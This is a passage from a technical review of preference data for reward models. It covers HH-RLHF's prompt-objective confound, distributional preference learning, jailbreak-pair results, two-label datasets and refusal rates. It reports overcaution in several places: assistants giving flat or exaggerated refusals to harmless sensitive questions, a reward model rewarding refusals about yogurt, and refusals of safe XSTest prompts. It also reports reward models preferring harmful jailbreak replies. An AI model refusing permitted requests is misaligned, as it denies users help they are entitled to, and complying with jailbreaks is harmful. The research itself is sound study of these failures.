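to the loss, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for $a$ is higher than one drawn for $b$.

Suppose a reply complying with a questionable request has an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and a refusal has an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that raters will choose the complying reply 60% of the time. An ordinary model could make the same prediction with two scores 0.4 apart, but those scores would not show that the complying reply is more controversial.

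In the "categorical" version, the model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1 instead of using a normal distribution. The loss again uses the probability that the preferred reply draws the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A small bonus for spreading the probability widely keeps training stable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on an artificial problem in which each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth $a$. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth either $2a$ or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss. DPL correctly gave these upper options a much wider spread of scores. The ordinary model's scores followed the Borda count rather than the average value.

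To summarise how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, they calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average scores}}{\text{variance of the average scores} + \text{average variance within a reply}}.$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means the text fully determines the score. The next table gives $r^2$ for DPL models trained on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels, or both. The third column restates the mean-and-variance result as the average variance within a reply divided by the variance between replies.

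| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | Variance within a reply ÷ variance between replies | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

Under the mean-and-variance model, the ratio of within-reply variance to between-reply variance is about seven times as high with the combined objectives as with helpfulness labels alone. Both versions of DPL detected the mixture without information about which objective applied to each pair.

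The $r^2$ values are useful only for comparisons within a column. The categorical model's value for harmlessness labels alone is 0.53, the same as the mean-and-variance model's for the mixture. Mistakes and disagreements among raters also lower $r^2$, so a low value alone does not identify the objective as the cause. In this case, the comparison with the two single-objective models shows that the objective is the cause.

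DPL also makes the questionable assumption that the two scores are drawn independently. In these data, one rater judges both replies by one objective. If a change of objective lowered the value of both replies by the same amount, every label would stay the same and DPL could not detect the change. It can detect hidden context only when that context makes labels contradict each other.

This suggests a test of routing that the paper does not report. A model that can infer the objective from the prompt has less hidden context. A DPL model trained on the original combined data should therefore have an $r^2$ close to the single-objective values, while a DPL model trained on relabelled data should have a much lower $r^2$. The difference would measure how much the original prompts reveal about the hidden objective.

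### Preferences between safe and harmful replies

A jailbreak prompt is written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Siththaranjan and colleagues took an existing collection of ChatGPT and Claude replies to such prompts and kept the 187 pairs in which one chatbot had replied safely and the other harmfully. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also tested the reward models on held-out pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. All the reward models began as Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta.

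| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Correct on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
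| Categorical DPL, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on both sets of labels falls almost halfway between the two models trained on one set each. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by the Borda count, under which a harmful reply that is much more helpful than a refusal can win enough comparisons to rank above it. They conclude that training a single reward model on two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks.

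A reply's cautious score is the 1st percentile of the score distribution DPL gives it, which is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ for a normal distribution. In the example above, the cautious score is −3.65 for the complying reply and −0.66 for the refusal, so the refusal now scores higher. A high rating from one objective can no longer make up for a very low rating from the other.

Compared with the ordinary model, the cautious categorical score reduced the number of harmful preferences from 47 to 25 out of 187, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness pairs by two points. Chance differences between prompts are unlikely to explain a reduction that large. The mean-and-variance version reduced the number only to 38, which could be due to chance. Some of the apparent benefit of caution comes from a poor baseline, since both DPL models did worse than the ordinary model when they ranked replies by average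 score.

Readers need to know which labels the models learned from to judge what these results show about the correlation in HH-RLHF. The main text describes the data as HH-RLHF, with half the comparisons judged for each objective. GPT-3.5 and relabelling appear only in an appendix, which does not specify which rows of the results used the new labels.

Two details suggest that all of them did. The researchers trained the single-objective models for two passes through their data and the combined model for one, so that each would take about the same number of training steps. This works out exactly if each objective has half the labels, as it does after relabelling. It would not work with all four original subsets, because the helpfulness half is almost three times as large as the other. (It would work with the base subsets alone, which are nearly equal in size.)

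The harmlessness model's 49.5% accuracy on helpfulness pairs is the stronger clue. Models that Bai and colleagues trained on the original red-team half did far worse than chance on such pairs. Relabelled training data would have included assistance prompts with harmlessness labels, which could explain a result near 50% if those labels partly measure helpfulness.

If this reading is right, the 25.1% applies to a dataset in which the objective is unrelated to the prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels might score harmful replies lower after prompts that resemble the red-team half, but be more likely to score them too high after other prompts. The paper gives no result for the original combined data, so it shows what happens when a model must average two objectives but not how the correlation changes the outcome.

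### A later paper that built on the same model

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, added another method to the comparison. They started from the ordinary reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained, kept every layer but the last fixed, and searched for many versions of the last layer.

The search begins with a population of 1,000 random versions. To select one, the program shuffles the training preferences and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the versions that rank each pair correctly. If no remaining version does, the program skips that preference, since it probably contradicts an earlier one. The selection ends when one version is left or the list runs out. The program repeats this with new shuffles until it has a full population, adds small random changes, and starts again, for 100 generations.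 Because each shuffle gives priority to different preferences, some versions end up favouring helpfulness labels and others harmlessness labels.

A DPL model can represent that opinions of a reply vary, but not that the same standard scores one reply highly and another poorly. Each member of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' population is a complete scoring rule, so it can represent a single standard applied to every reply. They score a reply with 100 of these rules and take the average, or the 10th percentile for a more cautious score.

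The average preferred the harmful reply in 17.6% of the jailbreak pairs and was right on 66.1% of the helpfulness pairs. With the cautious score, these figures were 15.0% and 65.7%. Caution helped little because the average already chose few harmful replies, and the cautious categorical DPL model still did slightly better on the jailbreak pairs. A method that sampled last layers by how well the Bradley–Terry formula fitted the preferences did much worse, preferring the harmful reply in 28.3% of the jailbreak pairs. Its cautious version was barely better on those pairs, and its accuracy on the helpfulness pairs fell to 50.4%.

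The paper describes its starting model as trained on HH-RLHF and does not mention relabelling. It also repeats the original figures for the ordinary and DPL models. A reader would naturally take the paper's 25.1% as a result for Anthropic's own labels, which most models trained on the dataset use. As of October 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova counted over 500 public reward models trained on HH-RLHF, and more than 28,000 downloads a month.

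Later work has used DPL more widely than the new labels. The code for *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues, includes both DPL versions as comparison models, but its datasets are an artificial one about pets and two derived from UltraFeedback, with no relabelled HH-RLHF pairs.

### Varying the correlation

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabelled pairs to build training sets of 30,000 pairs at six values of ρ between 0.5 and 1.0. At ρ = 0.9, for example, 3,000 of the pairs are inconsistent. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested every model separately on consistent and inconsistent pairs.

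Their models receive the objective $c$ in both training and testing, so they do not have to guess it. On an inconsistent test pair, a model might be told to judge responses to a red-team prompt for helpfulness. The instruction is correct and the model has followed it before, but at ρ = 1.0 it has done so only with the other type of prompt.

The models represent each conversation and candidate reply as an embedding $e(x,y)$ from Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model. Llama is frozen, so training changes only the smaller network on top of it. The researchers compared three designs for that network.

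**Objective as an input.** The base model takes the embedding and the objective together and returns a score, $r(x,y,c) = f(e(x,y), c)$. It trains with the usual loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w,c) - r(x,y^l,c)\big).$$

Like the prompt, the objective can affect a comparison only through an interaction with the reply, so the network has to learn how $c$ changes the worth of the reply's properties.

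**Separate heads.** One or more shared layers $g$ convert the embedding into a representation $z = g(e(x,y))$. One of two small output networks, called heads, then calculates the score $r(x,y,c) = h_c(z)$. The loss is the same, but each pair trains only the shared layers and the head for its own objective. The two heads can weight the same property of a reply differently, so the interaction is built in. At ρ = 1.0, however, the helpfulness head trains only on assistance prompts and the harmlessness head only on red-team prompts.

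**Separate heads with an adversary.** This design adds a classifier $\psi$ that tries to guess the objective from $z$. The classifier minimises the standard loss for a yes-or-no guess,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\sum \big[c\log\psi(z) + (1-c)\log(1-\psi(z))\big],$$

while the shared layers and the heads minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. The shared layers thus have two tasks: to keep what the heads need for scoring replies, and to remove whatever lets the classifier recognise the objective. If they succeed completely and the objectives are equally common, the classifier can only guess, and its loss stays at 0.693 per example. The hope is that a representation without clues to the collection will make each head's rule work on both types of prompt.

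The next table compares the first and last designs at the two ends of the range. The rows for the two mixed test sets are calculated from the other rows. "Same mixture" means a test set with the same ρ as the training data, which a developer gets by holding back some of the pairs.

| Model | Test pairs | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective as an input | Consistent | 60.9% | 64.1% | +3.2 |
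| | Inconsistent | 60.0% | 54.9% | −5.1 |
| | Same mixture as training | 60.5% | 64.1% | +3.6 |
| | Half of each | 60.5% | 59.5% | −1.0 |
| With an adversary | Consistent | 66.3% | 68.4% | +2.1 |
| | Inconsistent | 63.7% | 53.5% | −10.2 |
| | Same mixture as training | 65.0% | 68.4% | +3.4 |
| | Half of each | 65.0% | 61.0% | −4.0 |

Training on perfectly correlated data (ρ = 1.0) raises held-out accuracy by more than three points for both designs, but accuracy on inconsistent pairs falls almost to chance. Held-out accuracy does not reflect this drop because the held-out set at ρ = 1.0 contains no inconsistent pairs. Someone who looked only at held-out accuracy would therefore conclude that the perfectly correlated data were better. A larger test set from the same source would measure held-out accuracy more precisely, but it would still contain no inconsistent pairs.

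### What the adversary can remove

At ρ = 0.9, the adversary raised accuracy on inconsistent pairs from 55.9% to 58.9%. At ρ = 1.0, it did not help, and accuracy was 53.5%, slightly below the base model's 54.9%.

The likely reason is that at ρ = 1.0 nothing in training tests whether a head works on the other type of prompt. The shared layers can therefore defeat the adversarial classifier by making representations from the two collections look alike. For instance, they could represent an insult in a reply to a red-team prompt in the same way as an irrelevant aside in a reply to a recipe question. Both count against the reply, so each head still does well on its own collection. But the harmlessness head would then score an irrelevant aside as if it were an insult. The model's good accuracy on consistent pairs fits this account, because hiding the prompt type doesn't lower accuracy when each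 head is used on only one type.

With 3,000 inconsistent pairs in the training data, this works less well, because the harmlessness head is trained on some recipe questions and the representation has to keep the differences that matter for judging them. Relabelling a tenth of the pairs (ρ = 0.9) recovers 5.4 of the 10.2 points that the adversarial model loses between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1.0. That is a large gain for so few changed labels, if it holds in other datasets.

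The adversarial model differs from the base model in having both an adversary and separate heads for the two objectives, so the gap between them doesn't measure the adversary's effect alone. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type gives no information about the objective, so the adversary has little to remove. The adversarial model is still 3.7 points ahead on inconsistent pairs and 5.4 points ahead on consistent ones. Most of that lead presumably comes from the separate heads, which make it easier to value the same reply differently under the two objectives. The difference between the two designs with separate heads measures the adversary's own contribution.

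### How far the design supports the result

The largest problem is that the source of the labels changes along with ρ. Consistent pairs keep their human labels, while GPT-3.5 relabels the inconsistent pairs, so it supplies half the training labels at ρ = 0.5 and none at ρ = 1.0. A model trained without GPT-3.5's labels cannot learn any biases in them, such as a preference for longer or more polished replies. This alone would lower accuracy on the inconsistent pairs and raise it on the consistent ones, which is the observed pattern.

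A control experiment could separate the two effects by using GPT-3.5 to label the consistent pairs too, which would keep the source of the labels fixed while ρ changed. If accuracy on inconsistent pairs still fell by five to ten points, the correlation would be the cause.

Noise works in the other direction and hides part of the effect. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model would score only 75.5%. A model that picks the truly better reply with probability $t$ has a measured accuracy of

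$$A = 0.755\,t + 0.245\,(1-t).$$

Solving for $t$ raises the adversarial model's accuracy on inconsistent pairs from 63.7% and 53.5% to about 77% and 57%, so the drop grows from 10 points to 20. This correction assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of mistakes in the labels. A model that has learned GPT-3.5's habits would violate that assumption at ρ = 0.5.

The experiment differs from ordinary reward modelling because it gives the model the objective as an input. A standard reward model can't be told to judge a red-team prompt for helpfulness, so it can't fail in quite this way. The closest practical case is a developer who trains separate scores for safety and helpfulness, as Meta did for Llama 2, and then applies each to both kinds of prompt. For that developer, the result means that a safety score trained only on hostile prompts may be close to useless on ordinary ones.

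The effect of freezing Llama-3-8B is harder to predict. The frozen embeddings almost certainly contain the prompt type, since Bai and colleagues could identify it from a frozen model's activations with ten examples. A reward model that trained all its layers might form a better general concept of harm and do better on inconsistent pairs, or it might exploit the correlation more and do worse. The frozen embeddings do limit accuracy. The best result on consistent pairs was 68.4%, although the pairs come from both halves of HH-RLHF and are fewer than in most training runs on that dataset.

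### Why accuracy near chance fits with accuracy below chance

At ρ = 1.0, accuracy on inconsistent pairs is a little above 50%, but models trained on one original half and tested on the other score well below 50%. These results may seem contradictory because both come from testing models on a type of prompt that was absent from their training data.

Testing a helpfulness model on the red-team half changes both the prompts and the objective behind the labels, from helpfulness to harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's test changes only the prompts. The model scores responses to red-team prompts for helpfulness, and its preferences are checked against helpfulness labels.

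The worked example from the theory section shows how both results can be true at once. The next table gives the accuracy that the example's helpfulness model would have on red-team prompts under each explanation for the reversal between the two halves.

| Explanation for the reversal | Red-team prompts, harmlessness labels | Red-team prompts, helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt matters | 20% | 20% |
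| Only the objective matters | 20% | 80% |
| Each accounts for half | 20% | 50% |

The middle column shows transfer between the original halves, where all three explanations predict the same failure. The last column shows the relabelled pairs, where their predictions differ. In the bottom row, one model is far below chance on transfer and exactly at chance on the relabelled pairs.

The measured accuracies of 53.5% and 54.9% are closest to the bottom row and count against the idea that only the prompt matters. If only the prompt mattered, accuracy would be below 50%, and random errors in the labels could move it towards 50% but not past it. However, the margin above 50% is small, and GPT-3.5 and the reward model could agree more often than chance for a reason unrelated to either objective, such as both favouring clear, coherent replies.

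The result is stronger evidence against a pure effect of the objective, at least as a description of what the models learned. If each model had learned a rule for its objective that worked on any prompt, accuracy would have been nearly as high on inconsistent pairs as on consistent ones. The labels don't explain the gap, because the adversarial model reaches 63.7% on inconsistent pairs when it trains on some of them. The gap at ρ = 1.0 may arise either because what counts as helpful changes when the request is hostile, or because the models learned features that only work on familiar prompts.

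The published figure also combines two kinds of inconsistent pairs: red-team prompts judged for helpfulness and assistance prompts judged for harmlessness. An overall 54% could come from 65% on one kind and 43% on the other. The second kind is probably odder, since raters have to choose the less harmful of two replies that are usually both harmless.

Comparing the labels could show how much the objective matters, without any reward model. Each relabelled red-team pair has a worker's choice of the less harmful reply and GPT-3.5's choice of the more helpful one. GPT-3.5 and the workers disagree on 37% of pairs when they label for the same objective. A much higher rate on the relabelled pairs, where the objectives differ, would mean that the objective changes the preference even when the prompt and replies stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues published their data, so anyone could measure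 this rate by matching the relabelled pairs to Anthropic's originals.

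## Datasets that judge the same prompts by both objectives

People can also provide the kind of labels that GPT-3.5 added to HH-RLHF. A group at Peking University has built two datasets in which workers compare each pair of replies to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Every pair then has one label that matches its prompt type and one that doesn't, so ρ is 0.5 and the prompt doesn't indicate which objective a label is for.

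### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes its prompts from Anthropic's published red-team conversations and from a Chinese collection of safety tests. It keeps only the opening question of each conversation, so the prompts don't contain the bad earlier replies that help identify the red-team half of HH-RLHF. For the first release, Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, wrote several replies to each question.

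The workers labelled these replies in two stages. They first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, so an answer that defuses a dangerous question can count as safe. In the second stage, workers saw a prompt with several replies and their safety labels, and ranked the replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe reply had to come above every unsafe one. The researchers had originally asked workers to do everything in one step, but disputes over what counts as harmless made many of the rankings unusable. Splitting the task raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%.

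When ranking replies for helpfulness, workers were told to ignore law and morality and judge only whether a reply would "get the job done", so a more detailed plan for a crime counts as more helpful. Under the harmlessness instructions, a flat refusal is safe but a refusal with advice or facts is safer, so Bai and colleagues' "hostage negotiator" would rank well.

The second dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), uses newer models and automates more of the work. Language models wrote 78% of the prompts, with instructions to make each question violate a safety guideline. Filtering left 32% fewer garbled or unclear replies than in BeaverTails. Such replies were often preferred in the red-team half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 suggested labels with an analysis, which workers used to refine their own judgements. Workers also gave an overall preference that weighed both objectives.

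| | BeaverTails, larger release | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Preference pairs | 361,903 | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Workers | about 70 | 28 |

### One pair, two labels

In one PKU-SafeRLHF prompt, a person whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The first reply explains how to do it. The second warns that bribery is illegal and suggests asking a lawyer about lawful ways to settle.

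In the first stage, the first reply received an unsafe label and the second a safe one, which largely settles the harmlessness comparison in favour of the second. The second reply also won the helpfulness comparison, so both labels favour declining, even though the reply doesn't answer the question. The worker may have thought a lawyer would help the company more than a bribe, or the safety label may have influenced the judgement of helpfulness.

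In another published pair, the user wants to break into a government database, and both replies comply. The longer reply was labeled more helpful and the shorter one more harmless. Both comparisons use the same prompt and replies, so unless a label is wrong, the preference reversed because the objective changed. Because both replies comply, a refusal can't explain the reversal.

HH-RLHF can't provide this kind of evidence, because its prompts change along with the objective. In the theory section's simple model, where the margin for complying is $a + bt + kc$, those data reveal only the sum of the prompt's effect $b$ and the objective's effect $k$. Two labels on the same red-team pairs reveal $k$ directly:

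$$(a+b+k) - (a+b) = k.$$

### How often the two labels disagree

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025), a paper on training with conflicting preferences, reports that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in BeaverTails conflict in more than 50% of the data, and interprets this as a sign of strong conflict. But two unrelated labels would also disagree half the time, so the figure may not indicate strong conflict.

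Noise matters too. In the larger release, two workers with the *same* instruction agreed on only 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. By the calculation used earlier for Anthropic's workers, each worker then finds the correct answer about three-quarters of the time. If the errors in the two labels are independent, the chance that the labels differ is

$$P(\text{labels differ}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0.23\,\kappa),$$

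where $\kappa$ is the correlation between the correct answers for the two objectives. The labels would differ on 38% of pairs if the objectives always agreed, and on only 62% if they were always opposed. An observed rate of 55%, for example, would mean that the correct answers differ on about 72% of pairs. A figure just above 50% can therefore hide a considerable conflict, though it can also mean that the objectives are nearly unrelated.

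Reward models show more disagreement between the two objectives, partly because training averages out some of the noise. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used two public reward models, one trained on the helpful half of HH-RLHF and the other on the harmless half, to score the same replies from a language model that had not yet been optimised for either objective. The reward models agreed on which of two replies was better only 26% of the time. The result was almost identical for prompts from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

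However, each reward model had learned from one type of prompt and had to extrapolate to the other, so the 74% disagreement does not cleanly measure the difference between the objectives. Labeling each pair for both objectives removes this confound. The similar results on the two sets of prompts also suggest that each model applied much the same rule to all prompts, as Tanwar and Atanasova's single-objective models did on XSTest. The harmlessness model even rewarded refusals to describe the health benefits of yogurt.

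Any disagreement rate also depends on how the instructions define the objectives. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the two-label design to models that handle images, tells annotators to give a simple refusal without explanation a helpfulness score of 0. Under that rule, the two labels favor different responses whenever a bare refusal is compared with a detailed harmful answer. The PKU-SafeRLHF guide treats a refusal with safety advice as more informative than a bare one, and the advice also makes it safer, so both labels favor the same response.

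### Mostly harmful prompts, judged twice by the same people

Giving each pair two labels separates the objective from the prompt only for the prompts in the dataset, and those are mostly harmful. Neither dataset has many everyday questions, such as how to make an omelet. But BeaverTails does include questions that don't clearly call for refusal, such as whether a rich person should move to a mostly White or a mostly Black neighbourhood, so *Which Preferences to Train On?* overstates the case when it calls the BeaverTails prompts "genuinely harmful", with refusal as the correct response.

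The next table shows where labels from people are available for each combination.

| Prompts | Judged for helpfulness | Judged for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | HH-RLHF | – |
| Red-team | BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF |

A developer who wants a general assistant will usually add ordinary requests from another dataset, and then the correlation returns. Suppose somebody joins the first BeaverTails release, with 30,144 pairs that each have both labels, to the 118,263 helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF. The share of labels that match their prompt type is

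$$\rho = \frac{30{,}144 + 118{,}263}{2 \times 30{,}144 + 118{,}263} \approx 0.83.$$

If the developer uses only the harmlessness labels from BeaverTails, ρ returns to 1.0. Every harmlessness label in the mixture then belongs to a red-team prompt, so an assistance prompt again reveals the objective with certainty.

The mixture with both labels still improves on HH-RLHF. It fills three of the four cells, which is enough to estimate $a$, $b$ and $k$ in the simple model. It can't show whether the objective has the same effect on ordinary prompts, because those prompts have no harmlessness labels.

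Prompt type can also correlate with the objective in test sets. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains on both sets of PKU-SafeRLHF labels but draws 900 test prompts for each objective from largely different sources. A third of each test set comes from PKU-SafeRLHF. The remaining harmlessness prompts come from HarmfulQA and Toxic-Chat, and the remaining helpfulness prompts from TruthfulQA and UltraFeedback. If prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, HarmfulQA and Toxic-Chat count as red-team prompts, 83% of the test prompts match their objective, meaning red-team prompts test harmlessness and other prompts test helpfulness. A model that had learned to refuse any hostile-looking prompt would score better on such a test than it should.

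Another difficulty is that the same worker makes both judgements, with the safety labels in view. Somebody who has just seen that a reply is unsafe may find it less helpful, which could explain the bribery pair. Being asked two questions could also have the opposite effect, by suggesting that the answers should differ. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4's suggestions may add a shared bias, so its 82% agreement with the workers is weak evidence that either is right. Giving the two questions to different workers for a few thousand pairs would show how much the judgements affect each other. If the labels then disagreed more often, even after correcting for the extra noise from using separate workers, the single worker had probably been making them too consistent.

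A second label also doesn't guarantee that either reply is acceptable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) had the language model GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found that 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe. Only 16% of pairs had a safe winner and an unsafe loser. In most of the others, "less harmful" meant the better of two bad replies, as it often does in HH-RLHF. Researchers can, however, teach a model quite different contrasts from the same dataset, depending on which pairs they select. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), for example, used up to 9,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs for each objective and describes many of its harmlessness pairs as a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer.

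### Random assignment, recorded objectives and reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call controlled experiments with random assignment the gold standard for preference data. Here, researchers would take an existing prompt with two replies and have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the replies for either helpfulness or harmlessness, chosen at random. Each rater would answer only one question about a pair, so one judgement couldn't influence the other. Including both types of prompt would provide data for all four combinations of prompt type and objective.

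BeaverTails is a partial example, because its raters judged prompts that other people had written. Siththaranjan and colleagues randomised the objective across both types of prompt, but used GPT-3.5 instead of human raters. The main drawback of using people is that a rater who didn't write a request has to guess what its writer wanted, which probably matters more for helpfulness than for harmlessness. Random assignment also gives only one label per pair. Assigning two raters to each pair, one for each objective, would cost twice as much but would measure disagreement directly.

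Recording the objective with each label is much easier and already common. HH-RLHF's subset names give the objective, and BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF store helpfulness and harmlessness preferences separately. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) had human reviewers judge outputs separately for safety, helpfulness and the balance between them. Recording the objective allows a model to receive it as an input, but doesn't add the missing combinations of prompt type and objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models needed those combinations even with that input.

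Asking separate questions may also make the labels more reliable. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), another paper on the two-label approach, workers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but only 61.7% when giving a single combined preference. However, the larger BeaverTails release also used separate questions, and its agreement rates were about as low as 61.7%, so other factors must also affect agreement.

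Written reasons for a preference are harder to assess. The instructions for *Safe RLHF-V* already require a written explanation of which reply is safer. If a reason could apply to any prompt, a model might apply it to requests unlike those in the training data. But people can give a tidy reason for a choice they made on other grounds, and a reason given after a red-team prompt doesn't show what the same person would have preferred after an ordinary one.

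Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest inferring a person's objective from background information, such as earlier conversations. This might help with data from ordinary users, who get no instructions from a researcher. It is a weaker remedy because the objective is guessed rather than known, and users still choose their own prompts.

### Why removing reply artefacts is not enough

Many methods for making reward models more robust address artefacts of the reply, such as length or bold type, which can raise its score whatever the prompt. The confound in HH-RLHF instead lies in how the prompt changes the value of a reply.

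*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds training examples in which some replies were written for other prompts. If both replies were written for the prompt, the original winner still wins. If only one was, that one wins, and if neither was, they tie. A model that scores long replies higher regardless of the prompt will get many of these examples wrong. The method raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%.

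A refusal that won after a red-team prompt still wins there. When the same refusal is placed after a recipe question, it loses to a reply written for that question and ties with another reply taken from a different prompt. These examples counter a general preference for refusals, but they don't counter the rule that refusals are good after red-team prompts and bad after assistance prompts, and they may even strengthen it.

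Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, separate the two parts of the score explicitly. They found that a public reward model often kept nearly the same score difference between two replies when they swapped the prompt for an unrelated one. To correct this, they split the difference $\Delta r(x)$ into a prompt-free part $\Delta r_2$ and a prompt-related remainder. The prompt-free part is the value that satisfies

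$$E_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the average covers the prompts that could have produced both replies. Training then gives priority to pairs with a small prompt-free part.

In the theory section's worked example, the margin for complying is +1.39 after assistance prompts and −1.39 after red-team prompts. For two replies general enough to follow either type equally often, such as "Sure, I can help with that" and "Sorry, I can't help with that", setting $\Delta r_2 = 0$ gives

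$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1.39) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-1.39) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8 + 0.2) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The prompt-free part is therefore zero, and the whole preference counts as prompt-related. The method would give such pairs priority. That is reasonable if the model is responding to the harm in a request, but the calculation comes out the same if it is responding to insults or a familiar red-team template. (More specific replies fit fewer prompts, so more of their score difference would count as prompt-free.)

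In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a more general method with a similar limit. It divides a model's representation of a conversation into a part that sets the score and a part for irrelevant features such as length. An adversary is trained to predict the preferred reply from the second part, and training removes from that part whatever helps the adversary. They trained their dialogue model on HH-RLHF, where prompt type helps to predict the preferred reply once the model combines it with features of the reply. The training objective therefore doesn't favor removing prompt type from the part that sets the score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversary does target prompt type, but it too needs some inconsistent pairs in the training data.

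## What assistants trained on such data do

Users see the assistant's responses, not the reward model scores used to train it. The assistant may be more or less cautious than its reward model because its behavior also depends on the prompts used in training and how long training runs.

### The same reply to every sensitive question

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, these assistants recommended therapy or other professional help, which made them much less useful. A trace of this exaggeration remained in the final version. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion on such matters.

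The researchers attribute this to how easily a flat refusal could score well on red-team prompts. The assistant only had to recognise harmful requests, which is much easier than learning to be helpful, and the red-team data contained few better replies to learn from. More data of the same kind wouldn't have solved this, because if a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply, further comparisons would still favour it.

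To support this account, Bai and colleagues used a reward model with 52 billion parameters to score the replies that workers had compared, separately for each half of the data. They also used it to score the assistant's own replies to held-out prompts during training. The assistant's average score stayed within the usual range for the compared replies on assistance prompts, but on red-team prompts it rose into the upper tail, where few of the compared replies lay. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and probably not far enough on helpfulness.

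Comparing the two averages directly would mean little, because a reward model can add any amount to all the scores for a prompt. Comparing each average with the range for its own type of prompt largely avoids this problem. A reward model's scores are also least reliable in the upper tail, because it was trained on few examples there.

The partial remedy was to use a larger share of assistance prompts when training the assistant, without changing the reward model. According to the formula for the best assistant in the theory section, the best reply to a prompt depends only on the scores for that prompt. If training had reached that optimum, changing the mixture would have had no effect. Because the change helped, at least part of the problem probably arose in the assistant's training, where a habit learned on hostile prompts spread to mildly sensitive ones. One could check this by having the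 reward model score the exaggerated reply and an ordinary reply to the same harmless question. If the ordinary reply scored higher, the reward model did not cause the exaggeration.

### Assistants trained on the public dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on HH-RLHF. They chose models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any refusals to the dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

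Models were trained on three versions of the data: the helpfulness half, the full dataset, and a filtered dataset without any pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The filter removed 6,724 training pairs, about 4%. Each model then wrote 25 replies to every prompt in XSTest.

| Base model | Training data | Refusals, safe prompts | Refusals, unsafe prompts | Difference |
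|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 points |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% | 28 points |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% | 26 points |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1 point |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% | 28 points |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22 points |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1 point |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% | 37 points |
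| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% | 38 points |

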